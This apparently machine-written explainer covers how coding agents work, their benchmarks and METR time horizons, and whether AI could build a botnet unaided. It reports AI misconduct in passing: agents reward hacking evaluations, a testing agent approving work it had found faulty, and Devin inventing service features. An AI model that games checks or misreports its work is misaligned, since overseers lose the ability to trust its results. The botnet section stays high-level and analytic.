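# Can AI agents build complete software and websites on their own, and what does that mean for cyberattacks?

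## What does it mean for an AI to build software alone, and what is a botnet made of?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to plan, write, run and correct code with little or no human input. Around 2024, most AI help with programming was still autocomplete, where a tool proposed the rest of a line and a programmer accepted or rejected it. Since then, programmers have increasingly handed over whole tasks and reviewed the results, according to Gradient Institute's mid-2026 explainer *The massive change in how software is produced*.

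A botnet is a set of compromised devices that one operator controls remotely, often to send spam, steal data or flood a target with traffic. Botnets run on software, but whether an AI that can build software alone could also build and run a botnet alone depends on what "alone" means and on how much of a botnet is software.

### The working cycle of a coding agent

For example, the owner of a small website might ask a coding agent to fix a broken password-reset link. The agent reads the files that handle passwords, plans a change, edits the code, and runs the site and then the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message, corrects the code and tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to one widely used coding agent, groups these steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that the phases blend together over dozens of actions.

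A language model by itself only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's agent Codex turns that text into actions. A program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file. The program carries out any tool request, adds the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the user gets a message. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool request, so an agent can stop with the work unfinished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of an agent adding a "like" button to a website. The agent reads, edits, tests and returns something it judges to work, and the person still has to check it.

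The program around the model is the harness; some authors prefer the word scaffold. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, put it as a sum: an agent is a model plus a harness. They read the source code of eleven harnesses and found that each has to settle the same seven matters: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, the handling of memory, the rules on what may run, the coordination of several agents, and ways for users to extend the system. (An "evaluation harness" is something else, a program that runs finished agents against test tasks.)

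It is unclear how much the harness matters. The smallest one that Barbaste and colleagues studied has about 100 lines of code, and its reported results on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the models and dates differ. But UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides, cites an experiment in which the software company LangChain changed only the harness, and the score on 89 command-line tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest single gain came from requiring the agent to run its code before declaring itself done, because it had often just reread the code instead. A test result for "an AI" therefore always applies to a particular model in a particular harness.

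Every step of the loop adds text, and a model can take only a limited amount into account at one time. This limit is called the context window. Developers measure it in tokens, the short pieces into which software cuts text before the model processes it, and the model's own output counts toward it. When a session approaches the limit, the harness can replace the earlier parts with a summary, which is called compaction. The agent can then continue, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. If the website's owner said at the start that the logs must never contain email addresses, the agent might no longer have that rule by the fifth hour. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in a separate file.

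Tokens also cost money. A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, and therefore how much the attempt costs. An engineer at Anthropic reported in March 2026 that a group of agents had built a browser-based music-production program from a one-sentence request in about four hours, using $124 of tokens. With a tenth of that budget, the same agents would presumably have stopped partway. An agent that fails a large task may have had too small a budget, so the failure alone doesn't show that the task was too hard.

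Hidden tests are checks of the finished program that the agent cannot see while it works. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has it write a new program that behaves the same way. A large set of tests, 770 for the median task, then compares the behaviour of the two programs. If the agent could see the tests, it could write code that passes them and does little else. Hiding them makes that much harder, but as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a finite set of tests never covers everything a program does. For the website, hidden tests might try a wrong password or request another user's page without permission.

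### What a complete piece of software needs

Code that runs is only part of a working product. Gradient Institute compares writing code to drafting a paragraph, and building software to publishing and maintaining a service that thousands of people depend on.

Someone also has to choose the website's architecture: which programming language to use, how to divide the code, what a user's record contains, and which part checks that a visitor has logged in. These decisions come first and are hard to reverse because later code depends on them. The site also has dependencies, code by other people that it relies on, such as a library for protecting stored passwords. Their versions have to be compatible, and the owner has to replace a version when someone finds a flaw in it. A build process turns all this into something a server can run, and tests show whether the last change broke anything, such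 as the login page.

Deployment then puts the site on a server under its own domain name, with a database and a service to send the password emails. The owner needs accounts with suppliers, a way to pay them and the right credentials. For as long as the site is in use, it also needs upkeep, including backups, security fixes, repairs after crashes and replies to users who cannot log in.

An agent can write most of the architecture, the build and the tests as text, but deployment and upkeep depend more on access. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses data on Anthropic's own product, reports that 12% of the times the agent stopped on its own were due to missing credentials or access. Of the times a human interrupted the agent, 7% were because the person wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing by hand or deploying. These figures don't show that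 agents cannot deploy software, but they do show that people often keep control of access and deployment in ordinary use. Gradient Institute thinks AI could already handle everything for a simple website with little or no supervision. A site that stores passwords and personal data is a harder case than a page with opening hours.

### Task length, running time and human help

Claims that an AI "worked for hours on its own" tend to mix up three quantities.

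One measure of a task's difficulty is how long it would take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known measurement based on this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records their times. It then gives the tasks to agents and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a given success rate, for example 50%. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours.

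The second quantity is running time, which can be very different from the horizon. Anthropic found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in its coding agent lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for one of the models then in use. These figures are compatible because a better model may finish a harder task sooner, and a long run may only mean that the agent worked slowly.

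Another measure is how often a person intervenes. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Suppose an agent takes twenty minutes to build the website's login system, which would have taken a developer two days, and the owner steps in three times. Only the number of interventions helps show whether the agent did the job alone.

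Even a count of interventions can miss help that came before the run. Nobody stepped in while the music program was being built, but the engineer at Anthropic had earlier spent several rounds reading the testing agent's logs and rewriting its instructions, because the agent kept noticing real faults and then approving the work anyway. This matters a good deal for botnets, because an AI said to have built one "by itself" may have relied on help that a skilled person put into the harness in advance.

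### The parts of a botnet

In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports more than three million infected devices, mostly everyday equipment such as video recorders, web cameras and WiFi routers. The operators and their customers used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send traffic to one target until it stops responding.

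A botnet of this kind has six parts, and only some of them are software.

| Part | What it does | Is it software? |
|---|---|---|
| Program on each device | Receives orders and carries them out | Yes |
| Control server | Sends the orders and collects results | The program is; the machine is not |
| A way onto new devices | Installs the program without the owner's consent | Partly; it also needs a weakness in someone else's product |
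| Hosting and domains | Give the control server a place to run and an address | No; a supplier has to provide them |
| Upkeep after takedowns | Replaces lost servers, addresses and devices | Partly; the replacements have to come from somewhere |
| Source of income | Pays for the rest and makes the effort worthwhile | No; it needs customers or victims, and a way to receive money |

The program on the device and the program on the control server resemble ordinary software. They need an architecture, a build and tests, much as the website does.

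Getting onto new devices is a different sort of problem, because it depends on a weakness the builder does not control. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, reports that KimWolf appeared in October 2025 with a new way of reaching devices inside home networks. Its spread slowed somewhat after the security firm Synthient published the weakness behind it on January 2, 2026. Other botnets also copied the method and competed for the same pool of vulnerable devices. Code for spreading can lose its value within months, even if it is well written.

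Criminals buy hosting. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in several countries, describes providers that knowingly lease servers to criminals and do not cooperate in good faith with court orders or complaints. These providers increasingly resell capacity from legitimate companies, which may not know about it. An operator therefore doesn't need to know how to build a data centre, but does need money and a willing supplier.

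A botnet operator has to handle problems that a website owner would take to the hosting company. In the March operation, investigators seized domains and virtual servers to cut the botnets' communications. To continue after that, an operator has to find new servers and addresses and either regain contact with the infected devices or infect others, while investigators are still watching.

Botnet operators usually make money by renting the botnet to other criminals or by using it themselves to send spam and steal financial information, according to *Master of Puppets* (2015), a study of botnet operations. Researchers have long considered payment one of a botnet's weak points, because the money often passes through legitimate institutions. In the 2026 case, the operators sold access to the devices, and some of the attacks came with extortion demands.

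None of this seems to require a large organisation. Krebs on Security identified a 22-year-old Canadian as a core operator of KimWolf and reported that the other prime suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany.

### The inference in premises

With the terms in place, the argument from coding agents to botnets runs as follows:

1. Coding agents can build complete software systems without human help.
2. Malicious infrastructure, such as a botnet, is such a system.
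3. The parts of a botnet that are not software can also be automated.
4. Therefore AI could create and run botnets by itself.

In the tests that support premise 1, "complete" usually means that a program passes its checks. The agents in *ProgramBench*, for example, have no internet connection, and nobody expects them to rent a server or find a customer. Premise 2 is false under that narrow meaning, because half of what the table above lists falls outside it. If "complete" also includes hosting, upkeep and income, premise 2 becomes plausible, but then tests of this kind provide little evidence about premise 1.

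Premise 3 has to fill the gap, and it needs its own evidence from agents that buy services, handle money or break into other people's machines. It also has to hold when others are trying to shut the botnet down. The company that hosts an ordinary website wants it to stay online, but device makers, police and rival criminals all have reasons to want a botnet gone. A routine that works under normal conditions may not work just after a seizure.

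In the strict sense, an AI agent builds software "by itself" only if no person even sets the goal. A looser and more practical definition lets a person give the instruction and some starting money, but do no skilled work afterwards. If an agent can build a botnet by itself in this looser sense, people who could never have built one could get one. Neither definition covers a skilled criminal who has an agent write most of the code, however much damage results.

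Finally, the conclusion is only about what could happen. Someone who wants to attack a website but lacks the skill to build a botnet can already rent one, as the customers of the four botnets did. An AI that builds one from nothing would also have to compete with renting on price and effort.

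## Why did coding agents fail on large projects, and what changed?

### The agents of 2023 and 2024

AutoGPT, released in March 2023, was one of the first widely used programs to run a language model in a loop with little supervision. A user typed in a goal, and the program had OpenAI's GPT-4 split it into subtasks, search the web and write files. It often got stuck repeating the same subtask, and every attempt cost money. Developers blamed its memory, which lacked a usable record of what it had already done.

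Test results from the same year were poor too. *SWE-bench* (2023) tested whether models could fix 2,294 reported problems in twelve popular Python projects by changing the code. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. A separate program picked out the files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote its change without exploring the project, so this was not yet a test of agents.

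Devin, from the start-up Cognition, was a full agent with its own browser, editor and command line. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), it solved 79 of 570 of these problems (13.86%), working without human input for up to 45 minutes on each. The same report puts Claude 2 at only 4.80% even when given the exact files to edit, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. Some of Devin's failures were incomplete solutions. For example, one problem called for a new option in all of a project's datasets, and Devin added it to several but missed two.

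Users outside the company had less success. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report that Devin succeeded at three of 20 tasks and failed at 14, with three unclear results. It moved data from one online service to another without trouble. But when they asked it to put several applications into one deployment on a hosting service that doesn't allow this, it tried for more than a day and made up features the service didn't have. The sample is small, and the testers chose the tasks themselves. They also couldn't predict which tasks would work, which is about as serious as the failure rate for anyone who wants to delegate a project.

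According to Gradient Institute, the strongest models went from solving about a third of SWE-bench Verified in mid-2024 to roughly 95% by mid-2026. The benchmark is a human-checked set of 500 such problems. Most of them require changing only a few lines, though, and scores on building whole programs are lower.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step spoils the result, its chance of completing t steps correctly is pᵗ. With 99% success per step, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing a 100-step task. Raising the success rate to 99.9% per step gives it about the same chance on a task ten times as long, with 1,000 steps.

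*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves this formula for length and finds that an agent with per-step accuracy p reaches success rate s on tasks of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can manage. This may partly explain why agents improved so quickly on long tasks while progress on short questions looked gradual.

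The formula is only a rough guide because an agent that runs its code can notice a wrong step and redo it. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but finds and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. If it repairs 99 out of 100, it has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps. These figures leave out the extra steps that repairs take and the new errors they can introduce. The rate of lasting errors limits how long a task an agent can complete, and better checking can lower that rate even if the model is no more accurate at each step.

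### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Early agents were bad at fixing their mistakes. *SWE-agent* (2024), which describes an early harness, reports that with GPT-4 Turbo, 51.7% of 2,294 runs contained at least one failed edit. The agent usually recovered, but became less likely to as failed edits accumulated. In a set of 248 unsuccessful runs, repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the failures. In an extreme case described in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), an agent tried and failed 183 times to replace text in one file before reaching its cost limit. *Programming with Pixels* (2025) found that agents working through a screen and mouse also tended to repeat a failed action instead of trying something else.

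So the steps were not independent. One error made the next more likely, and in that case the simple formula is too optimistic.

Sinha and colleagues tested this in isolation. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, and then one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, yet even the best model had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, well above the rate on the first turn.

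The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The larger the share, the worse the model did at turn 100. Bigger models handled the length of the conversation better, but not the errors in it. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

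"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy stayed stable with thinking switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training favors completing the task over producing a plausible continuation. A simpler possible explanation, which they also offer, is that the model's earlier reasoning is removed from the conversation, so it works out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without thinking, which supports this second explanation.

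Cognition's *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* offers some evidence from coding. It compares Devin running on o1-preview, an early thinking model, with Devin running on the older GPT-4o. With o1-preview, Devin backtracked more often and was more likely to find the root cause of an error than to patch the symptom. When Sinha and colleagues had models add up many numbers in a single turn, the large model DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six steps without reasoning, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%. But Cognition sells Devin, and Sinha and colleagues tested addition, so neither result shows how much reinforcement learning on long coding tasks contributed.

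### Knowing that the work is wrong, and when to stop

An agent can repair only the errors it notices. Husain and colleagues asked Devin for a colour theme for a website and got one that looked right. When they changed it, the site's colours stayed the same because they came from the default theme.

Tests can provide the missing signal. Devin solved 23% of a sample of 100 problems when Cognition gave it the grading tests, compared with 13.86% in the main experiment. Part of the difference is due to extra information, though, because some of the tests require an error message whose exact wording nobody could guess from the problem description.

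By 2026 the typical failure had changed, and agents stopped too early. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran Codex on *ProgramBench*, where agents rebuild a program and can compare their version with the original. They read all 17 single-agent runs with GPT-5.6 Sol on seven hard tasks. Every run ended right after the program passed one of the agent's own checks, and those checks were narrow. For a database tool, the agent's tests never connected to a database. On another task, atlas, the agent stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests.

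Adding a short instruction to first try out the original program's whole interface raised the result on atlas to 75%. Across the hard tasks, it added 6.7 percentage points on average and made a run 50% more expensive. The median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the average gain. The instruction didn't help the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Without it, that model already worked for 67 minutes on average before stopping and passed 73.5% of the hidden tests, compared with 32 minutes and 56.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

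Most software projects have no original to compare with. Lyu and colleagues tested an agent on four tasks that had only a written specification. When they told it to check every example in the specification, its score fell on all four tasks. More checking seems to help mainly when the agent has something reliable to check against.

The same goes for larger token budgets. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped on atlas after an hour at 81.7%, and when the researchers made it continue for four hours, it reached 91.1%. On delta, a tool that shows differences between files, the same model stayed at 74.8% for almost five of its eight hours. A bigger budget allows more attempts, but they help little if the agent keeps looking in the wrong place or, like the agent with 183 failed edits, would only make more edits that fail.

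### What long sessions forget

Long runs also overflow the context window. AutoGPT repeated subtasks, and an agent on a large project may lose track of why it made an early decision and write later parts that don't fit it. Gradient Institute describes the opposite problem, where agents build on early design decisions and then resist undoing them, even when the decisions are wrong.

Compaction and notes in files are the usual remedies for forgetting. Lyu and colleagues tested both in very long runs. They took the code that a single agent had produced after 8 to 12 hours, when progress had slowed, and had work on it continue either in the old session with automatic compaction or with the conversation cleared every three hours, so that the agent had to learn the state of the project from the files.

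The fresh sessions made faster progress than the old ones during the first hour in all six comparisons, which covered three tasks and two models. In five of the six, the two methods ended with similar results. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on delta. The old session spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a wide range of options and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

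Compaction lets an agent keep working, but it can carry over a narrow view of what remains to be done. The experiment also shows that a new session can resume a large project from its files alone. Much of what an agent needs to remember can therefore be stored outside the context window, as long as it has been written down.

### Several agents at once

Splitting a project among multiple agents might solve several of these problems at once. A main agent starts sub-agents, each with an empty conversation, assigns each one part of the work, and combines the results. Two studies from late 2026 measured the effect of this approach.

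Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from *ProgramBench* and 30 from NL2Repo, a test in which an agent writes a Python library from a specification. They ran each task with a single agent and again with permission to use sub-agents, for up to four hours. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 354 tasks from five tests on Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, with and without sub-agents, for a total of 2,124 runs. Their tests range from SWE-bench Verified to LoopsBench, where an agent develops a project through a series of dependent stages.

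| Study | Test and agent | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with sub-agents | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | NL2Repo, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times the money |
| Lyu and colleagues | ProgramBench, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times the money |
| Lyu and colleagues | ProgramBench, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times the money |
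| Li and colleagues | LoopsBench, Codex with GPT-5.4 | 52.1% | 58.1% | 4.5 times the tokens |
| Li and colleagues | LoopsBench, Claude Code with Opus 5 | 45.8% | 48.7% | 1.4 times the tokens |
| Li and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code with Opus 5 | 90.6% | 78.7% | 2.1 times the tokens |

The gains in Lyu and colleagues' study are small. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and more than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task. The average rose in all three generations of the model they tried, so the effect is probably real. But for the same money, a single agent did as well or better.

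Li and colleagues found that using sub-agents multiplied total token use by 1.41 to 3.31, depending on the product. The change in the share of fully solved tasks ranged from a loss of 11.9 points to a gain of 2.3. Working in parallel usually didn't save time, and average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Results were better on larger projects. Averaged over the three products, sub-agents lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 points on the benchmark with the smallest programs and raised it by 4.3 points on LoopsBench, which has the largest.

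Some of the losses come from tight deadlines. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. Its main agent divided the commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Time ran out before they finished, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. In another run, 17 sub-agents investigated a program but none was assigned to write it, and the result passed no tests. Lyu and colleagues set a four-hour limit, which probably prevented many such failures and may explain why their results look better.

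More time would not have prevented all of the failures. Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents and found coordination failures in 650 of them. A third of these failures involved shared files or settings, for example when one agent overwrote another's work. Lyu and colleagues describe a subtler problem in a rebuilt compiler, where the main agent added a check that rejected any text in quotation marks followed by a line break. This broke every program that imports another file. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and did not find the error. Single agents made such mistakes too, but the mistakes did more damage in runs with sub-agents.

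Splitting a project among sub-agents can also leave necessary work unassigned. When an agent rebuilt the programming language Lua, it gave each of nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. Two of the libraries needed access to the internals of the core program, but no agent had the task of providing it. The version built by a single agent passed 76 tests that this version failed, and the missing access accounts for 69 of them.

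Extra agents help when the parts of a project are separate, or when a second attempt is worth having. On one *ProgramBench* task, Codex's main agent and a sub-agent each wrote a version of a game environment. The main agent combined the better parts of both and passed 292 of 391 tests, while the single agent's program didn't build. In the very long runs on delta, the version with sub-agents finished clearly ahead at equal cost. GPT-5.6 Sol alone put all 7,728 lines of its program into one file, while the sub-agents produced 22 files.

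Sub-agents help partly by doing checks that a single agent could have done itself. On sixteen hard *ProgramBench* tasks, their average advantage over a single agent fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. With that last model, the single agent worked longer before stopping than the group did.

### Training on whole projects

To train a model on long projects, developers need many long tasks and an automatic way to score the results. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) presents RepoFactory, a system that makes such tasks from existing open-source code.

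RepoFactory turns a Python project that has its own tests into a training environment. One agent gets the project running in an isolated container, and another writes a specification of what the project does and which functions it offers. The system then hides the original code, and the model in training has to rebuild the project from the specification. A hidden set of tests scores the result between 0 and 1.

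Many of these environments are faulty or too easy at first, so an agent revises each one for up to 12 rounds. It tries to increase a quality score, Q = A × C × S:

- A is 1 if the original code passes all the tests and the untouched workspace scores zero. Otherwise it is 0.
- C measures how interconnected the code is. It is the share of all pairs of functions in which the first can reach the second through a chain of calls.
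- S measures size: log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of outside packages) − 2. A project with 4,000 lines and nine packages gets about 2.6.

The score is the product of the three factors, so even a large project scores zero if its tests are broken. Calculating these numbers doesn't require a model to attempt the task, which keeps computing costs low. In a trial with 500 projects, the repairs raised the number of valid environments from 169 to 347.

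RepoFactory produced 10,159 environments. A large model, Qwen3.8-Max, attempted each one five times, and the researchers kept 10,947 of the better attempts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train a much smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to imitate these attempts. They did not use reinforcement learning, although the same environments could supply the scores it needs.

The small model's score on NL2Repo rose from 23.8% to 46.4%. For comparison, the researchers trained the small model on about as many attempts by the same large model at tasks from six existing collections of software-engineering problems, and it scored between 22.6% and 25.2%. Neither the large model nor the number of attempts can explain the difference, so the kind of task matters a great deal.

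Some of the gain may come from familiarity, since NL2Repo also asks for Python projects built from a specification. The model improved by 1.3 to 6.8 points on four tests of other kinds of work. Even so, a model small enough for many organisations to run themselves slightly outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 45.1%, on building a project from a specification. The largest AI companies are therefore not the only ones that can train models better on long tasks.

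## How long a task can a coding agent finish?

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an agent can finish by how long they take a person. For the best agents, it rose from about five minutes in 2024 to about twelve hours in February 2026 and at least sixteen hours by May. METR's original set of tasks has too few hard ones to measure how much agents have improved since then.

### How METR calculates the figure

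METR says the human times come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR counts only successful attempts and, if a task has several, takes the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. If there are no usable times, a researcher usually estimates how long the task would take. The current set has 228 tasks, with human times from one second to more than 20 hours.

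METR then uses a separate small set of tasks to choose a suitable harness for the model, and runs the agent six to eight times on each of the 228 tasks. A program scores every run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the task, and correct the scores of those runs.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results. In the version that METR describes in an analysis from March 2026, an agent's chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t is

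p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR picks the values of h and β that best fit the agent's results. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon with a slope of 1 and a tenth with a flatter slope of 0.6.

### What the horizon does not mean

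An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. In its answers to common questions, METR describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with that last group.

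The hours also reflect how long a task would take a newcomer. METR compares its testers to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project, and someone who works on it every day would often be much faster. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem. Much of the upkeep of a website or a botnet consists of short, recurring jobs. For those, an agent's failure rate on short tasks matters more than its time horizon, and an agent that gets 98% of them right still fails 20 in every thousand.

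METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR also expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### From five minutes to sixteen hours

The table shows METR's estimates for some of the leading models of their time. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models. The correction lowered them by up to 20%.

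| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |
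| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and raised the possibility of faster growth since 2024. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. It was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In the table, the horizon doubled just over seven times in the 21 months from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, which is close to the 89-day pace.

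Some of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Switching to the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper even though the models are the same.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same improvement in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AIs, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier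 range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably makes the trend since 2024 look faster than the underlying improvement.

The growth rate holds up better than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if all the human times were wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

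### Why the measure ran out

To find the task length at which an agent starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. In the larger set, 31 take at least eight hours, only five take 16 or more, and none takes over 30. With so few long tasks, METR cannot tell where a very strong agent's success rate would drop below half. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that this is why the interval for Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

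The human times for long tasks are also unreliable. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. When METR compared such estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Some of the tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to be there only because someone overestimated their length. Treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some horizons remain above eight hours even then, so overestimates can't account for the whole result.

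A handful of tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. It succeeded every time at one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Most likely, the model is good at this type of work and the five tasks have too much influence on the estimate.

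The 50% horizon also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the changed data describe a better agent. The standard curve allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the data contain no tasks beyond 30 hours that could bring it down. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

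Reward hacking is also a problem, because an agent that cheats on a long task gets credit for a day or more of human work unless a reviewer notices. METR removed or rewrote some tasks for this reason when it enlarged the set. The set has only a few of the longest tasks, so a few wrongly scored runs can change the results a great deal.

The overall rise is not in doubt, because an increase from five minutes to several hours is much larger than any of these errors. But the differences between the latest models are not much larger than the errors, and METR's data can't establish whether Mythos Preview has a horizon of ten hours or fifty.

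### Twelve hours at 50%, about one hour at 80%

For Opus 4.6, METR's curve gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon. A simple model of failure predicts a smaller gap between the two.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents might have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. This is the arithmetic of compounding errors again, with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

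p = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, and it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of length h, it has a 25% chance of finishing one twice as long. Its 80% horizon is then h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32h. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is 3.9 hours, more than three times the 80% horizon on METR's curve.

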